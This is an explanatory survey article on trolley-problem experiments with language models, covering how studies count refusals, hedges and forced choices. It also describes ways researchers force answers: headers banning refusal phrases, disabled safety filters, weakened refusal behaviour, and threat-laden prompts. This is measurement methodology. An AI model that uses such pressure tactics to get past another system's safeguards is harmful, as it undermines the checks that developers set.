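# Refusals, hedges and forced choices in trolley experiments on language models

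## What is a trolley experiment on a language model, and what can come back as an answer?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy about when, if ever, it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. Philippa Foot posed the first version in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the problem its name. Psychologists turned it into a questionnaire item, and researchers now put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know which option a model picks, how its picks compare with people's, and whether a change of wording alters them. Often the model declines with an apology or lays out both sides without choosing, and the researcher has to decide how to treat that response.

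### The dilemmas and what people choose

Philosophers and psychologists call a case a sacrificial dilemma when harming or killing one person would save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path, which would stop the trolley but kill that person.

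People treat the two cases differently, even though the numbers of dead and saved are the same. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the choices of 70,000 website visitors. On average across countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley and 51% chose to push the person off the bridge. Awad and colleagues point to two differences between the cases. The death on the side track is a foreseen side effect of saving the five, whereas the death of the person on the bridge is the means of saving them. Pushing someone also takes personal force, which flipping a switch does not.

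Those percentages need care when used as a baseline for models. The visitors selected themselves, and of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in a follow-up survey, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. This may have raised the footbridge figure. Visitors also had to pick one of two pictures shown side by side, and the analysis kept only those who answered every scenario, so the human baseline also comes from forced choices and leaves out non-answers.

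A 2020 survey gave professional philosophers more ways to respond. Of 1,736 respondents, 63% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13% towards not switching, according to PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* results page. About 8% were undecided, 6% held that there is no fact of the matter, and 5% found the question too unclear to answer. In the same survey, 22% favoured pushing in the footbridge case and 56% were against it, according to PhilPeople's *Footbridge*.

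A third set-up swaps the trolley for a self-driving car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game in which a car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, each of one to five characters. Players see both outcomes and click the one they prefer. The game varies nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are people or pets, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Across about 40 million decisions, players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones.

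### How a model produces its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. Early tokens therefore strongly influence later ones. For example, a refusal becomes much more likely once a response has begun with an apology.

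Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draws vary. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible next tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 2 they become 55% and 45%. At temperature zero the program by convention always picks the most likely token, so every recorded answer would be "Yes", and the record would not show that "No" had a 40% probability at temperature 1.

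Researchers set the temperature differently. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, set it to zero when they put Moral Machine questions to 19 models in 107 languages. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, used the default temperature of OpenAI's API and gave each model each prompt 1,000 times in a first experiment and 100 times in a second that tried several wordings. A percentage in the 2024 study is a share of different scenarios, whereas a percentage in Himmelreich's is a share of repeated answers to a single scenario.

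After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Part of this, called safety training, teaches the model to decline some requests, such as requests for help with violence. A trolley question is harmless, but it asks the model to say who should die. Jin and colleagues found that safety-tuned models tended to avoid a clear answer, and they rewrote their prompts to counteract this.

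### From a prompt to a data point

*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes software for giving psychological questionnaires to language models and prints its trolley prompts in full. In one of them, the reader is driving a trolley whose brakes have failed, with five workmen on the track ahead and one on a spur to the right. The two options are to do nothing or to turn the trolley and hit the single worker. A standing instruction before the question tells the model to act as a survey participant with a given surname, to use only the listed options, and to choose the closest one if none seems correct. The model must also give its answer in JSON, a rigid format that a program can read.

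The model then generates at most 64 tokens at temperature 1. The software strips out stray characters, extracts the answer, and checks the text for apologies and refusals. If it finds none, it counts how often each option's number and label occur in the text and picks the option with the most matches. It records a tie as "inconclusive" and a response with no match as "not present". The response is reduced to one row in a table, recording that this model chose option 2 on this question. Schelb and colleagues collected 750 such responses from each model, spread over three versions of the dilemma, and reported the percentage that favoured acting.

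A choice can get lost at each of these steps. For example, a response that mentions both options equally often and chooses the second only in its last words would count as a tie. Schelb and colleagues also trained a small language model to do the matching, hoping it would handle negations and synonyms better, but simple counting did substantially better on 484 responses they had labelled by hand.

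### Four kinds of response

Suppose a prompt describes the switch case, offers "A. Do nothing" and "B. Pull the lever", and asks for a single letter. The responses in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Committed answer | "B" | It clearly picks a listed option. |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't decide who should live or die." | It explicitly declines to answer. |
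| Hedge | "Pulling the lever saves more people, but it also makes you the cause of a death. Thoughtful people disagree." | It discusses the dilemma and commits to neither option. |
| Invalid answer | "C. Shout a warning to the workers." | It matches no option on the list. |

Refusals, hedges and invalid answers are all non-answers, but they can be hard to tell apart in real data. Himmelreich sorted responses into "Yes", "No", "Other" for engagement without a clear answer, and "N/A" for refusal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often opened with an apology for being unable to give a straightforward answer and then discussed the dilemma at length. A coder who read only the first sentence would have called these responses refusals, but Himmelreich coded them as "Other", following an earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that he was trying to replicate.

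The line between a hedge and a committed answer causes more trouble, because moving it changes the number of choices counted. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) includes a hand-coded list of 31 trolley responses from a small model made by Meta. Some are plain commitments, such as a statement that the speaker would order a soldier to pull the lever. Another response begins by denying that there is a single right answer, then presents pulling the lever as a common argument without adopting it. Its verdict is left blank. A third describes diverting the trolley as morally justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective". Its verdict is also blank, with a note that it is borderline, but a more generous coder could reasonably have counted it as a choice to pull the lever.

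Some recent systems, which their makers call decision models, avoid the problem by returning a choice from a list and a probability instead of prose. In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, Landes (2026) put the switch case to one called Jev and to 13 others. Jev chose to pull the lever, as did 11 of the others in most of the 24 wordings he tried. A decision model can refuse or hedge only if someone lists that as an option. Otherwise, the closest it can come is a probability near one half. When Landes asked whether Jev should push its own server off the footbridge to save the people below, three runs gave probabilities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.51. He averaged them to 0.52 and recorded a push.

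### The utilitarian rate, and an objection to its name

Studies usually summarize their results in one figure. The utilitarian answer endorses sacrificing fewer people to save more, which means pulling the lever in the switch case and pushing in the footbridge case. The utilitarian rate is the share of responses that give this answer, which depends on whether the researcher counts non-answers as responses. In Moral Machine studies, the nearest equivalent is the share of cases in which the model saves the larger group. Jin and colleagues measure it on scenarios that mostly have the same type of character on both sides, but in different numbers. A choice between one boy and one elderly man has no utilitarian answer in this sense, since one person dies either way.

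The name comes from utilitarianism, the theory that we should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone's welfare equally. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015) that the name is misleading. He points out that Foot and Thomson took utilitarianism to be false and used trolley cases to work out a puzzle within deontological ethics, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. They did not devise the cases to separate utilitarians from their opponents.

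His main argument is that being willing to sacrifice one person to save others doesn't show that someone is a utilitarian. Utilitarians reject every rule that stands in the way of the greatest total good, while someone who would push the man off the bridge has set aside one such rule in one emergency and may hold firmly to others about lying, property or loyalty to family. Ordinary morality also lets people consider numbers and override rules to prevent a great harm, so someone could give the same answer without being a utilitarian. Egoists, too, reject conventional rules as readily as utilitarians do.

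Evidence from people points the same way. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues gave 194 Americans four dilemmas involving close-up harm, including the footbridge case. Those who endorsed more sacrifices scored higher on a psychopathy scale (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient about business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). Both correlations are modest, with the first accounting for about 8% of the variation between people, and none of the dilemmas was as impersonal as pulling a lever. More tellingly, across their studies Kahane and colleagues found no link between endorsing sacrifice and impartial concern for others, even after they controlled for antisocial tendencies. A later paper, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, lists the markers of concern they had looked at, which included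 willingness to give money to people in poor countries and identification with humanity as a whole. Endorsing sacrifice was either unrelated or negatively related to these markers.

Researchers still call pulling the lever the "utilitarian" answer. The label identifies the answer precisely, because a simple utilitarian calculation recommends it. Psychology papers have also used the label for two decades, which makes new results easy to compare with old ones. Kahane and colleagues use the word themselves, in quotation marks. Himmelreich defines "Yes" as the utilitarian answer but warns that the label may overstate what a "Yes" measures. In this usage, a utilitarian rate of 90% describes a set of responses to trolley cases, and does not show whether the model would favour the greater good over a promise, a friend or a rule about honesty.

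### When doing nothing is an option

The set-ups also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Awad and colleagues state in their switch and footbridge texts that the five die if the man at the tracks does nothing. Doing nothing is therefore both the default and the non-utilitarian answer. We can't tell from a single answer whether a respondent who leaves the lever alone thinks killing is worse than letting die or is just reluctant to act.

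The original Moral Machine also has a default, since the car stays on course unless it swerves. But the game randomizes which group is spared if the car stays on course, so over many scenarios researchers can distinguish a preference for leaving the car alone from a preference for saving the larger group. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps this feature, with swerving or staying as one of the nine factors varied across 10,000 scenarios for language models.

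Jin and colleagues noticed that models reacted to the word "swerving" itself, so their prompt lists two groups and has the model complete a sentence about which one the car should save. Neither group dies by default. This wording removes one source of distortion, but researchers can't tell from the answers whether a model is reluctant to intervene. In the switch case, a refusal leaves the trolley heading for the five, so some people treat it as a choice of inaction, whereas under Jin and colleagues' wording a refusal favours neither group.

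## How often do models decline to choose, and what makes them decline?

Almost every figure on how often models decline a moral dilemma comes from researchers who were trying to prevent it. They wanted to count choices, so they demanded a single letter, banned the usual excuses, reworded the question (as Jin and colleagues did) or asked again until the model answered. Their figures show how often models declined despite these measures. An ordinary user who puts the same dilemma to the same model may well see it decline more often. The researchers also differed in how hard they pressed for an answer, so a rate of 24% in one study and 1% in another need not mean that the first set of models was more reluctant.

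### Refusals in spite of a ban on refusing

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice, which has 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The other 680 are ambiguous. In one, a dying mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and in another, a prison guard must either use deadly force or let the inmates escape. Few of the published examples look like a trolley problem, but many involve a choice between two serious harms.

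In trial runs, some models replied that as AI assistants they could not make the decision, though some of these replies still stated a preference. Scherrer and colleagues therefore put a header above every question. For questions with lettered options, it limited the model's vocabulary to A or B, and it forbade any answer that started with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". They asked each question in six forms (three styles of question, each with the actions in both orders) and sampled every form of an ambiguous scenario ten times at temperature 1. That makes 40,800 responses per model, so a 1% refusal rate would mean about 400 refusals.

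In the clear scenarios, only Google's PaLM 2 refused at all, returning an empty response in about 1% of queries. The ambiguous scenarios drew more refusals, with or without a header. One reply from Anthropic's Claude v1.3 was "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer." Five models had relatively high refusal rates: PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and three much smaller models. Invalid answers stayed around or below 1% for most models in both sets of scenarios.

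Some of the refusals recorded for small models may not be real refusals. In the clear scenarios, many of their responses began with "I cannot" and then ran on into random text. Scherrer and colleagues did not count these as refusals, because the models seemed to be copying the phrase from the header that banned it. In the ambiguous scenarios, small models again commonly produced a bare "I cannot ...", but these responses were included in the refusal rate. Some of them were probably copied too, in which case the instruction against refusing caused some of the recorded refusals.

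GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 are different, since most of their refusals referred to the scenario in hand. Both also belonged to the small group of models with clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, favoring one action by about 80% to 20% on average. So a model can refuse often and still strongly favor one action when it answers. Scherrer and colleagues left invalid answers out of the calculation, and if a model gave no valid answer to some form of a scenario, they entered 0.5 for it. A model that refused ten times out of ten therefore got the same score as one that picked each action five times.

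### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 41 dilemmas

*Human Realignment*, by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), has the most detailed counts of how often models decline to choose in sacrificial dilemmas, though two of its three models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2022 and 2023. Engel and his colleagues are legal scholars who wanted to know whether a judge could steer a model's moral advice by telling it which principle to apply. They gave the models 41 trolley problems and similar cases and asked them to choose between intervening and doing nothing. GPT-3.5 answered each case 100 times at each of up to three temperatures.

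GPT-3.5 often gave neither answer, which Engel and colleagues coded as an abstention. They kept a separate category for text they could not parse. With no guiding principle in the prompt, GPT-3.5 abstained in 24% of responses. They then added one of three principles to the prompt. The deontological principle describes human dignity as absolute and forbids weighing lives against each other. The balancing principle uses much the same language but allows weighing, and the utilitarian principle says to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 abstained under each principle in the footbridge case and in the transplant case, where a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five.

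| Principle in the prompt | All 41 cases | Footbridge case | Transplant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 75% | at most 7% |
| Deontological | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| Balancing | 80% | 100% | at most 26% |
| Utilitarian | 5% | 0% | 71% |

No single rule explains all of GPT-3.5's abstentions in the table. The dilemmas and the two permitted answers were the same in every row, so the subject of death and the demand for a fixed answer are not enough to explain them. Engel and colleagues suggest that the model could save the larger number more easily than it could obey a ban on counting lives, which fits the first column but not the last. In the transplant case, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose to do nothing without an added instruction, but mostly stopped answering when told to save as many lives as possible. It may have abstained because the instruction conflicted with a strong prohibition, but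 that doesn't explain the footbridge case, where it never abstained and chose to do nothing every time despite the same instruction.

GPT-4 was far more willing to choose, and Engel and colleagues conclude that the tendency to refuse had essentially disappeared. That is fair on average, but the footbridge case is a large exception. With no principle in the prompt, GPT-4 abstained in 49.7% of its footbridge responses and did nothing in another 44%, so it pushed the man in only about 6%. The footbridge is one of 41 cases, so these abstentions add little more than one percentage point to GPT-4's overall abstention rate. The gruesomeness of the act doesn't explain them, since GPT-4 consistently chose to cut up the healthy patient in the transplant case.

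In their main analysis, Engel and colleagues counted every abstention as a decision not to intervene and dropped the unparsable responses. This is defensible if the question is what happens to the five people when the adviser says nothing. It also means the comparison with human subjects counted a quarter of GPT-3.5's unguided responses as choices, although the model had not chosen.

### Ten attempts at a valid answer

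By 2025, models had become cheap enough that researchers could ask again when a model didn't answer. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested 85 models on 640 versions of the self-driving-car dilemma. They required each model to write its reasoning under one heading and only "A" or "B" under another. If a response contained a refusal or broke the format, they sent the prompt again, up to ten times.

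Most models needed fewer than two attempts per scenario on average, but a few needed many more. The researchers found that many apparent refusals were actually answers in the wrong format, though they call this observation anecdotal and give no count. They also noticed that subtle changes to the prompt could shift the response rate considerably. One version of the prompt asked for the decision first and the reasoning second, under the heading "Scratchpad". The models overwhelmingly put the scratchpad first anyway, until the researchers renamed it "Reasoning". A program that strictly checked the format could have rejected those responses even if they contained a clear choice.

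An average of just under two attempts per valid answer can mean that almost half of all attempts failed. The response rate after ten attempts is even less informative. If a model refuses 40% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so practically every scenario ends with a valid answer. The first-attempt rate is the best measure of how often a model declines.

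### The model that would not choose

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked each model to analyse a dilemma and pressed it for a clear choice if it had not made one. They recorded a refusal only if the model still declined. Several models declined at first, but seven of the eight eventually chose to pull the lever: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. In the footbridge case, Gemini chose to push and the other six chose not to. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in both cases, on the ground that it would not make a personal decision.

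Mistral's other answers rule out squeamishness about death as the reason it declined to choose in the trolley problem. In a lifeboat dilemma with nine people and room for eight, it left an elderly grandmother behind, citing her expected contribution. It also approved of a husband who steals a drug to save his wife. Yet it declined to choose in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them, in which nobody dies. Neuman and colleagues think a model's willingness to choose depends on whether it accepts the role the prompt assigns to it. Mistral would explain the logic of each option but decline to be the one who decides. That is plausible for the trolley problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't explain why Mistral chose in the lifeboat dilemma, which also gave it a role. The study recorded only one choice per dilemma, so we can't tell how often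 Mistral would have answered differently.

### Decisiveness and saying yes

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the "decisional assertiveness" of 14 models from six companies. The researchers took 27 dilemmas from an online game called Absurd Trolley Problems and posed each one in ten ways, using a neutral default and nine moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism or family loyalty. The instructions told the model to answer "without evasion", and each dilemma ended with the words "You must answer". The researchers also switched off safety filters where they could.

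Ding and colleagues, however, measure assertiveness as the share of "Yes" answers, where "Yes" means pulling the lever. A model that firmly answered "No" to all 27 dilemmas would score zero. On average, models intervened 66% of the time under the default prompt, 82% under utilitarianism and 31% under family loyalty. The finding that reasoning made models more decisive likewise means that they pulled the lever more often. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, went from 59% to 66% "Yes" when it reasoned before answering. The paper reports 3,780 yes-or-no decisions from 3,780 combinations of model, dilemma and outlook, so no non-answers remain in the data.

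Some of the reluctance may have survived in the explanations models gave when they were not allowed to evade the question. Ding and colleagues also checked whether each explanation supported its answer. Under the default prompt, 8% of explanations contradicted the answer, for instance by arguing against pulling the lever after a "Yes", compared with 14% under deontology.

### What a hedge looks like

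These studies show little of what models write when they can answer in any format. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* provides some evidence for Meta's small Llama model, with 31 coded trolley responses. Each response answers a different version of the lever problem, always with five lives against one. In 15 versions the researchers changed the mechanism, so that the reader has to press a button, lie to the conductor or bribe a bystander. In the other 16 they kept the lever and changed who the people are. Nineteen responses recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 made no definite recommendation.

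Unlike GPT-3.5's refusals, most of those 11 responses discuss the case, often at length, and include a confidence rating. In seven of them, the model gives a confidence of 8 out of 10 without choosing an option. In the plain lever version, for example, it concludes that the decision depends on one's moral and philosophical perspective, then rates "my confidence" at 8.

A response counts as a choice only if it makes a clear recommendation, in any grammatical form. Reporting what a utilitarian would do, or what "most people" would argue, is not enough. One response that recommends sabotaging the rail counts as a choice, despite ending with the statement that there is no one right answer. Another calls pulling the lever "the most rational choice", adds almost the same disclaimer, and counts as no choice. A reasonable reader could disagree about the second one. Of the 11 responses coded as no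 choice, at least six are marked as borderline in the coding notes, and most of these lean towards pulling the lever. If a more generous coder accepted five of them as choices, the share of responses without a choice would drop from 35% to 19%. An AI assistant generated the codes and the researchers checked them against the texts, but no human coder has repeated the work independently.

Responses were uncommitted somewhat more often when the prompt named a group (seven of 16) than when only the mechanism changed (four of 15). The seven include both versions that set the reader's family against strangers and both that set people of the reader's own faith against others. The paper suggests that the words for the group may draw the model into a different style of answer, or that training may have taught it to be careful about ranking groups of people. A difference this small could also be chance,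 since each version got only one response, and the model gave confident recommendations in both directions in the versions about sports fans.

### Four causes, and how to tell them apart

An answer may be missing for at least four reasons. Training may have made the model cautious about the subject. A filter run by the model's provider may have blocked the prompt or the response, in which case the model itself did not decline. The model may have chosen but failed to put its choice in the required form. Or the question may leave out information a sensible person would want before answering. These causes tend to produce different evidence, and each can be tested for in a different way.

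| Cause | Typical trace | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained caution | A refusal or hedge that mentions the dilemma or the model's being an AI | Keep the format and ask for a harmless choice instead. The non-answers should stop. |
| Provider's filter | An empty response, an error or the same stock message each time | Switch the filter off, or run a downloadable model on a private computer. |
| Format failure | A readable choice in the wrong place, or text that copies the instructions | Allow free text and have a person read it. |
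| Missing information | A question back, or "it depends" followed by a fact | Supply the fact. |

MoralChoice comes close to the first of these tests by accident. It used the same header and question forms for clear and ambiguous scenarios, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 refused mostly in the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous descriptions were also longer, averaging 36 words against 15, but greater length should also have produced more invalid answers, and those stayed around 1% for most models. Trained caution is the natural explanation. A stricter test would compare copies of one model from before and after the relevant training. Some developers release such copies, and Samway and colleagues used several pairs to study how models reason, so similar pairs could be used to count refusals.

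How much a company stresses safety is a poor guide to which models will decline to choose. Neuman and colleagues list safety-focused training as the distinguishing feature of Claude Opus 4.1, which chose in every dilemma they gave it. They describe the Mistral family in terms of efficiency and access. Engel and colleagues found nothing in the published documentation for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from which a lawyer could have foreseen that GPT-3.5 would refuse to decide hard cases.

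Filters are easy to overlook because a blocked answer can look like a refusal by the model. Samway and colleagues reached many of their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to models from many companies and can apply its own moderation. For the two Claude models, they chose a setting that bypasses that moderation. Otherwise, a block by OpenRouter could have been recorded as a refusal by Claude. PaLM 2's empty responses in MoralChoice also look like the result of a filter, but its refusals in the ambiguous scenarios do not, because most of them discussed the scenario. A model can evidently fail to answer for two different reasons in the same survey, and a single refusal rate combines them. Ding and colleagues avoided part of this problem by turning filters off, but they did not do a second run with the filters on, so it is unknown how many answers the filters would have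 removed.

A successful retry is weak evidence that the first response failed because of formatting. At temperature 1, a formatting error may well disappear on the next attempt, but so may a refusal that the model produces only some of the time. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the failed responses, or a second program has to search their full text for a choice. Testing a simpler format also helps, because if the non-answers disappear when the model can reply in plain prose, caution did not cause them.

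Missing information is the hardest cause to identify, because a forced choice usually hides it. In one of Samway and colleagues' scenarios, the car must save either a man or a woman, with no other details about them. In the response they print, the model finds no moral basis for preferring either and picks the man at random. Answering "either" would have been just as reasonable. Several dilemmas in *Pull or Not to Pull?* leave out even more, at least as the paper prints them. One states only that a trolley is heading towards five sentient robots, and asks what you do. Another states only that you are a reincarnated being who will live forever. Neither mentions a lever or what pulling it would do, but the model still had to answer "Yes" or "No".

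The uncommitted Llama responses mostly say that the decision depends on one's values or principles, so more detail about the track or the people would not settle it. If anything is missing in these cases, it is a view about which values to apply. When Engel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a principle to apply, the utilitarian one nearly eliminated its abstentions, while the other two roughly tripled them.

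### Has declining become rarer?

Language models have become less likely to decline when someone presses them to choose. In 2023 GPT-3.5 abstained in a quarter of sacrificial dilemmas even though the prompt allowed only two answers. Two years later seven of eight leading models chose in both trolley cases once a researcher insisted. Huang tested models from 2026 with free-text questions and found that they nearly always committed to an option, which suggests that the change is not just due to stricter prompts. Refusals did not fall steadily, however. GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, still often opened with an apology in Himmelreich's experiments.

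There is less evidence about how models respond when first asked. Neuman and colleagues mention that several of their models initially declined, but do not say how many or in which dilemmas. Samway and colleagues' retries also obscure how often models first declined. Some of the apparent progress may therefore be a change in how easily models give way when asked again.

The footbridge case is the best-documented example of a dilemma that models decline to answer. GPT-3.5 abstained on it three times as often as on the average dilemma, and it was the one case where GPT-4 clearly failed to decide. By 2025 it no longer stood out, since the only model that declined to push had also declined to pull the lever. Choices between named groups of people may also prompt non-answers, but the evidence is much weaker and comes from one small model. The transplant case shows that the number of lives at stake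 has little to do with whether a model answers. It also sets five lives against one, but GPT-3.5 answered it almost every time until Engel and colleagues told the model to maximize the number of lives saved.

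## How do researchers get a choice out of a model?

Suppose a model answers the switch case 100 times with no restriction on format. It declines or hedges 90 times, pulls the lever seven times and leaves it alone three times. A researcher who wants a choice has to deal with the 90 answers that don't give one. The table shows the usual formats, each with an invented prompt that would follow the trolley story.

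| Format | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Should you pull the lever? Answer only yes or no." |
| Lettered options | "A. Pull the lever. B. Do nothing. Reply with one letter." |
| Sentence completion | "Of these two options, the right one is to" |
| Rating scale | "Pulling the lever is right. Rate your agreement from 1 to 7." |
| Structured output field | "Return JSON with one field, 'choice', set to 'pull' or 'leave'." |
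| Asking again | Any of the prompts above, sent again until a valid answer arrives |
| First-token probabilities | "A. Pull the lever. B. Do nothing. Answer:" (a program reads the probabilities of "A" and "B") |
| Decision model | "The lever should be pulled." (the model returns a number from 0 to 1) |

A model may not follow an instruction to answer yes or no. Researchers can instead use a program that blocks every word except "yes" and "no", which produces a choice for every question, including those the model would have refused to answer.

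### Yes, no or a letter

A model told to answer only yes or no can still write "I can't make that decision." A strict program for reading responses will record this as invalid, but one that simply searches for "yes" and "no" will find a "no" in "There is no right answer" and record a vote against pulling the lever. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) splits a response with no valid option equally among all the options, much as Scherrer and colleagues entered 0.5 for missing answers.

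Even a clear "yes" doesn't show whether the model treats pulling the lever as required or merely allowed, or whether some further fact would have changed its answer. A yes-or-no question also names only one act, and language models have shown acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, added open-text questions to its agree-or-disagree items for that reason. Lettered options name both acts, which should reduce this bias, but they introduce position bias and leave out the same information as a yes or no.

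Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, measured how well instructions to pick an answer work. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political statements with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. When they showed ten models the four answers without requiring them to pick one, three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers and the fourth gave one. The most compliant model, an early Mistral model, answered 76% of the statements.

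Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Yet 63 contained arguments for both sides, 22 contained arguments for one side only, and six were refusals to answer. A program that labels all 100 "invalid" therefore discards 22 responses with a visible leaning.

Next, the researchers made the instruction increasingly insistent. The mildest version told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest added that otherwise the researcher would lose their job and a grandmother would die. The early Mistral model now complied every time and the GPT-3.5 models at least 81% of the time. GPT-4 hardly ever complied, whatever the wording. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the researchers added threats. More pressure didn't reliably produce more answers, so a study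 that drops models with too few valid answers will keep different models depending on how it words the instruction.

Those models date from 2023. Newer ones usually make a choice. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates for six recent models on 18 forced choices between two values. In English, Claude Opus refused 5.1% of the time and Claude Fable 5 refused 0.6%. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never refused.

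### Finishing a sentence in 107 languages

In MultiTP, a multilingual study by Jin and colleagues, the prompt lists the two groups that the self-driving car could save, then begins the answer with a clause ending in "it should save", which the model has to complete. A refusal would read oddly there, so a model that would otherwise have refused often names a group. The format also leaves no room before the choice for the model to say that it finds the question unanswerable or is picking at random.

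One team wrote 460 short scenarios in English, used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages, and listed the two groups in both orders. They put the resulting 460 × 107 × 2 = 98,440 prompts to 19 models. Paid online workers checked the translations in 44 languages. A sentence stem is harder to translate than a question. In German or Japanese, the verb "save" normally comes after the people saved, so the gap at the end of the English sentence belongs in the middle.

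From the answers, Jin and colleagues calculated six percentages for each model: how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. They compared these with the choices of human players of the Moral Machine. If *h*ᵢ is the human share on preference *i* and *m*ᵢ is the model's share, the misalignment score is

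√Σᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²,

which runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all from Meta's Llama 3 family. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on every preference. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was furthest from the human answers because it tended to go all one way or all the other. It saved humans over pets 100% of the time, for example.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the model's answers. Some of it may come from the temperature of zero, which can make a model that slightly favors one option choose it every time. All 19 models had the same setting, so it can't explain why GPT-4o mini was more extreme than the others. But it does make the comparison with people uneven, since a human share of 60% reflects disagreement between individuals.

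The unfinished sentence didn't eliminate refusals. GPT-3, the oldest model in the study, refused 12.1% of the time, and newer models refused significantly more often. Jin and colleagues also weakened the refusal behaviour of some open models, but some refusals remained.

Models gave definite answers about humans versus pets and about larger versus smaller groups, but avoided sensitive subjects such as gender. So MultiTP's measure of saving more lives, the one closest to a utilitarian rate, is probably the least affected by missing answers. The gender measure is more affected, yet across the 19 models it had the strongest correlation with the misalignment score (0.87), so the models' apparent distance from human opinion depends heavily on questions they tended to avoid.

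Jin and colleagues also tested whether the wording affected the choice, using five paraphrases of each prompt with two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five paraphrases produced the same choice in 76% of cases, whereas random choices would do so 37.5% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, at least two of the five paraphrases produced a different choice from the rest.

### Rating agreement from 1 to 7

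On a rating scale, a model can hedge by choosing the midpoint. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-statement questionnaire that psychologists developed for people. Five statements concern impartial generosity, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need. The other four concern harm for a greater good, such as whether it is sometimes necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage if more people are saved. The model rates its agreement from 1 to 7, where 4 means it neither agrees nor disagrees.

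Models' answers depend on how a scale is presented, so the researchers wrote six versions of the instruction. Some used numbers and others used words, and some ran from agreement to disagreement rather than the reverse. The researchers collected ten responses to each version of each statement, or 540 per model, and averaged them after converting the reversed scores to match the others.

Averaging cancels a fixed preference for one number, but it can also make a model with no opinion appear neutral. If a model answers "5" whatever the statement and whichever way the scale runs, its answer counts as 5 on the ordinary scale and 8 − 5 = 3 on the reversed scale, so the average is a neutral 4. A model that swings between 1 and 7 also averages 4. Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of their 30 measurements (two for each model) because the responses varied too much, using a cut-off they chose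 by looking at a histogram. The model that always answers "5" would pass this check because its adjusted ratings are never more than one point from the average.

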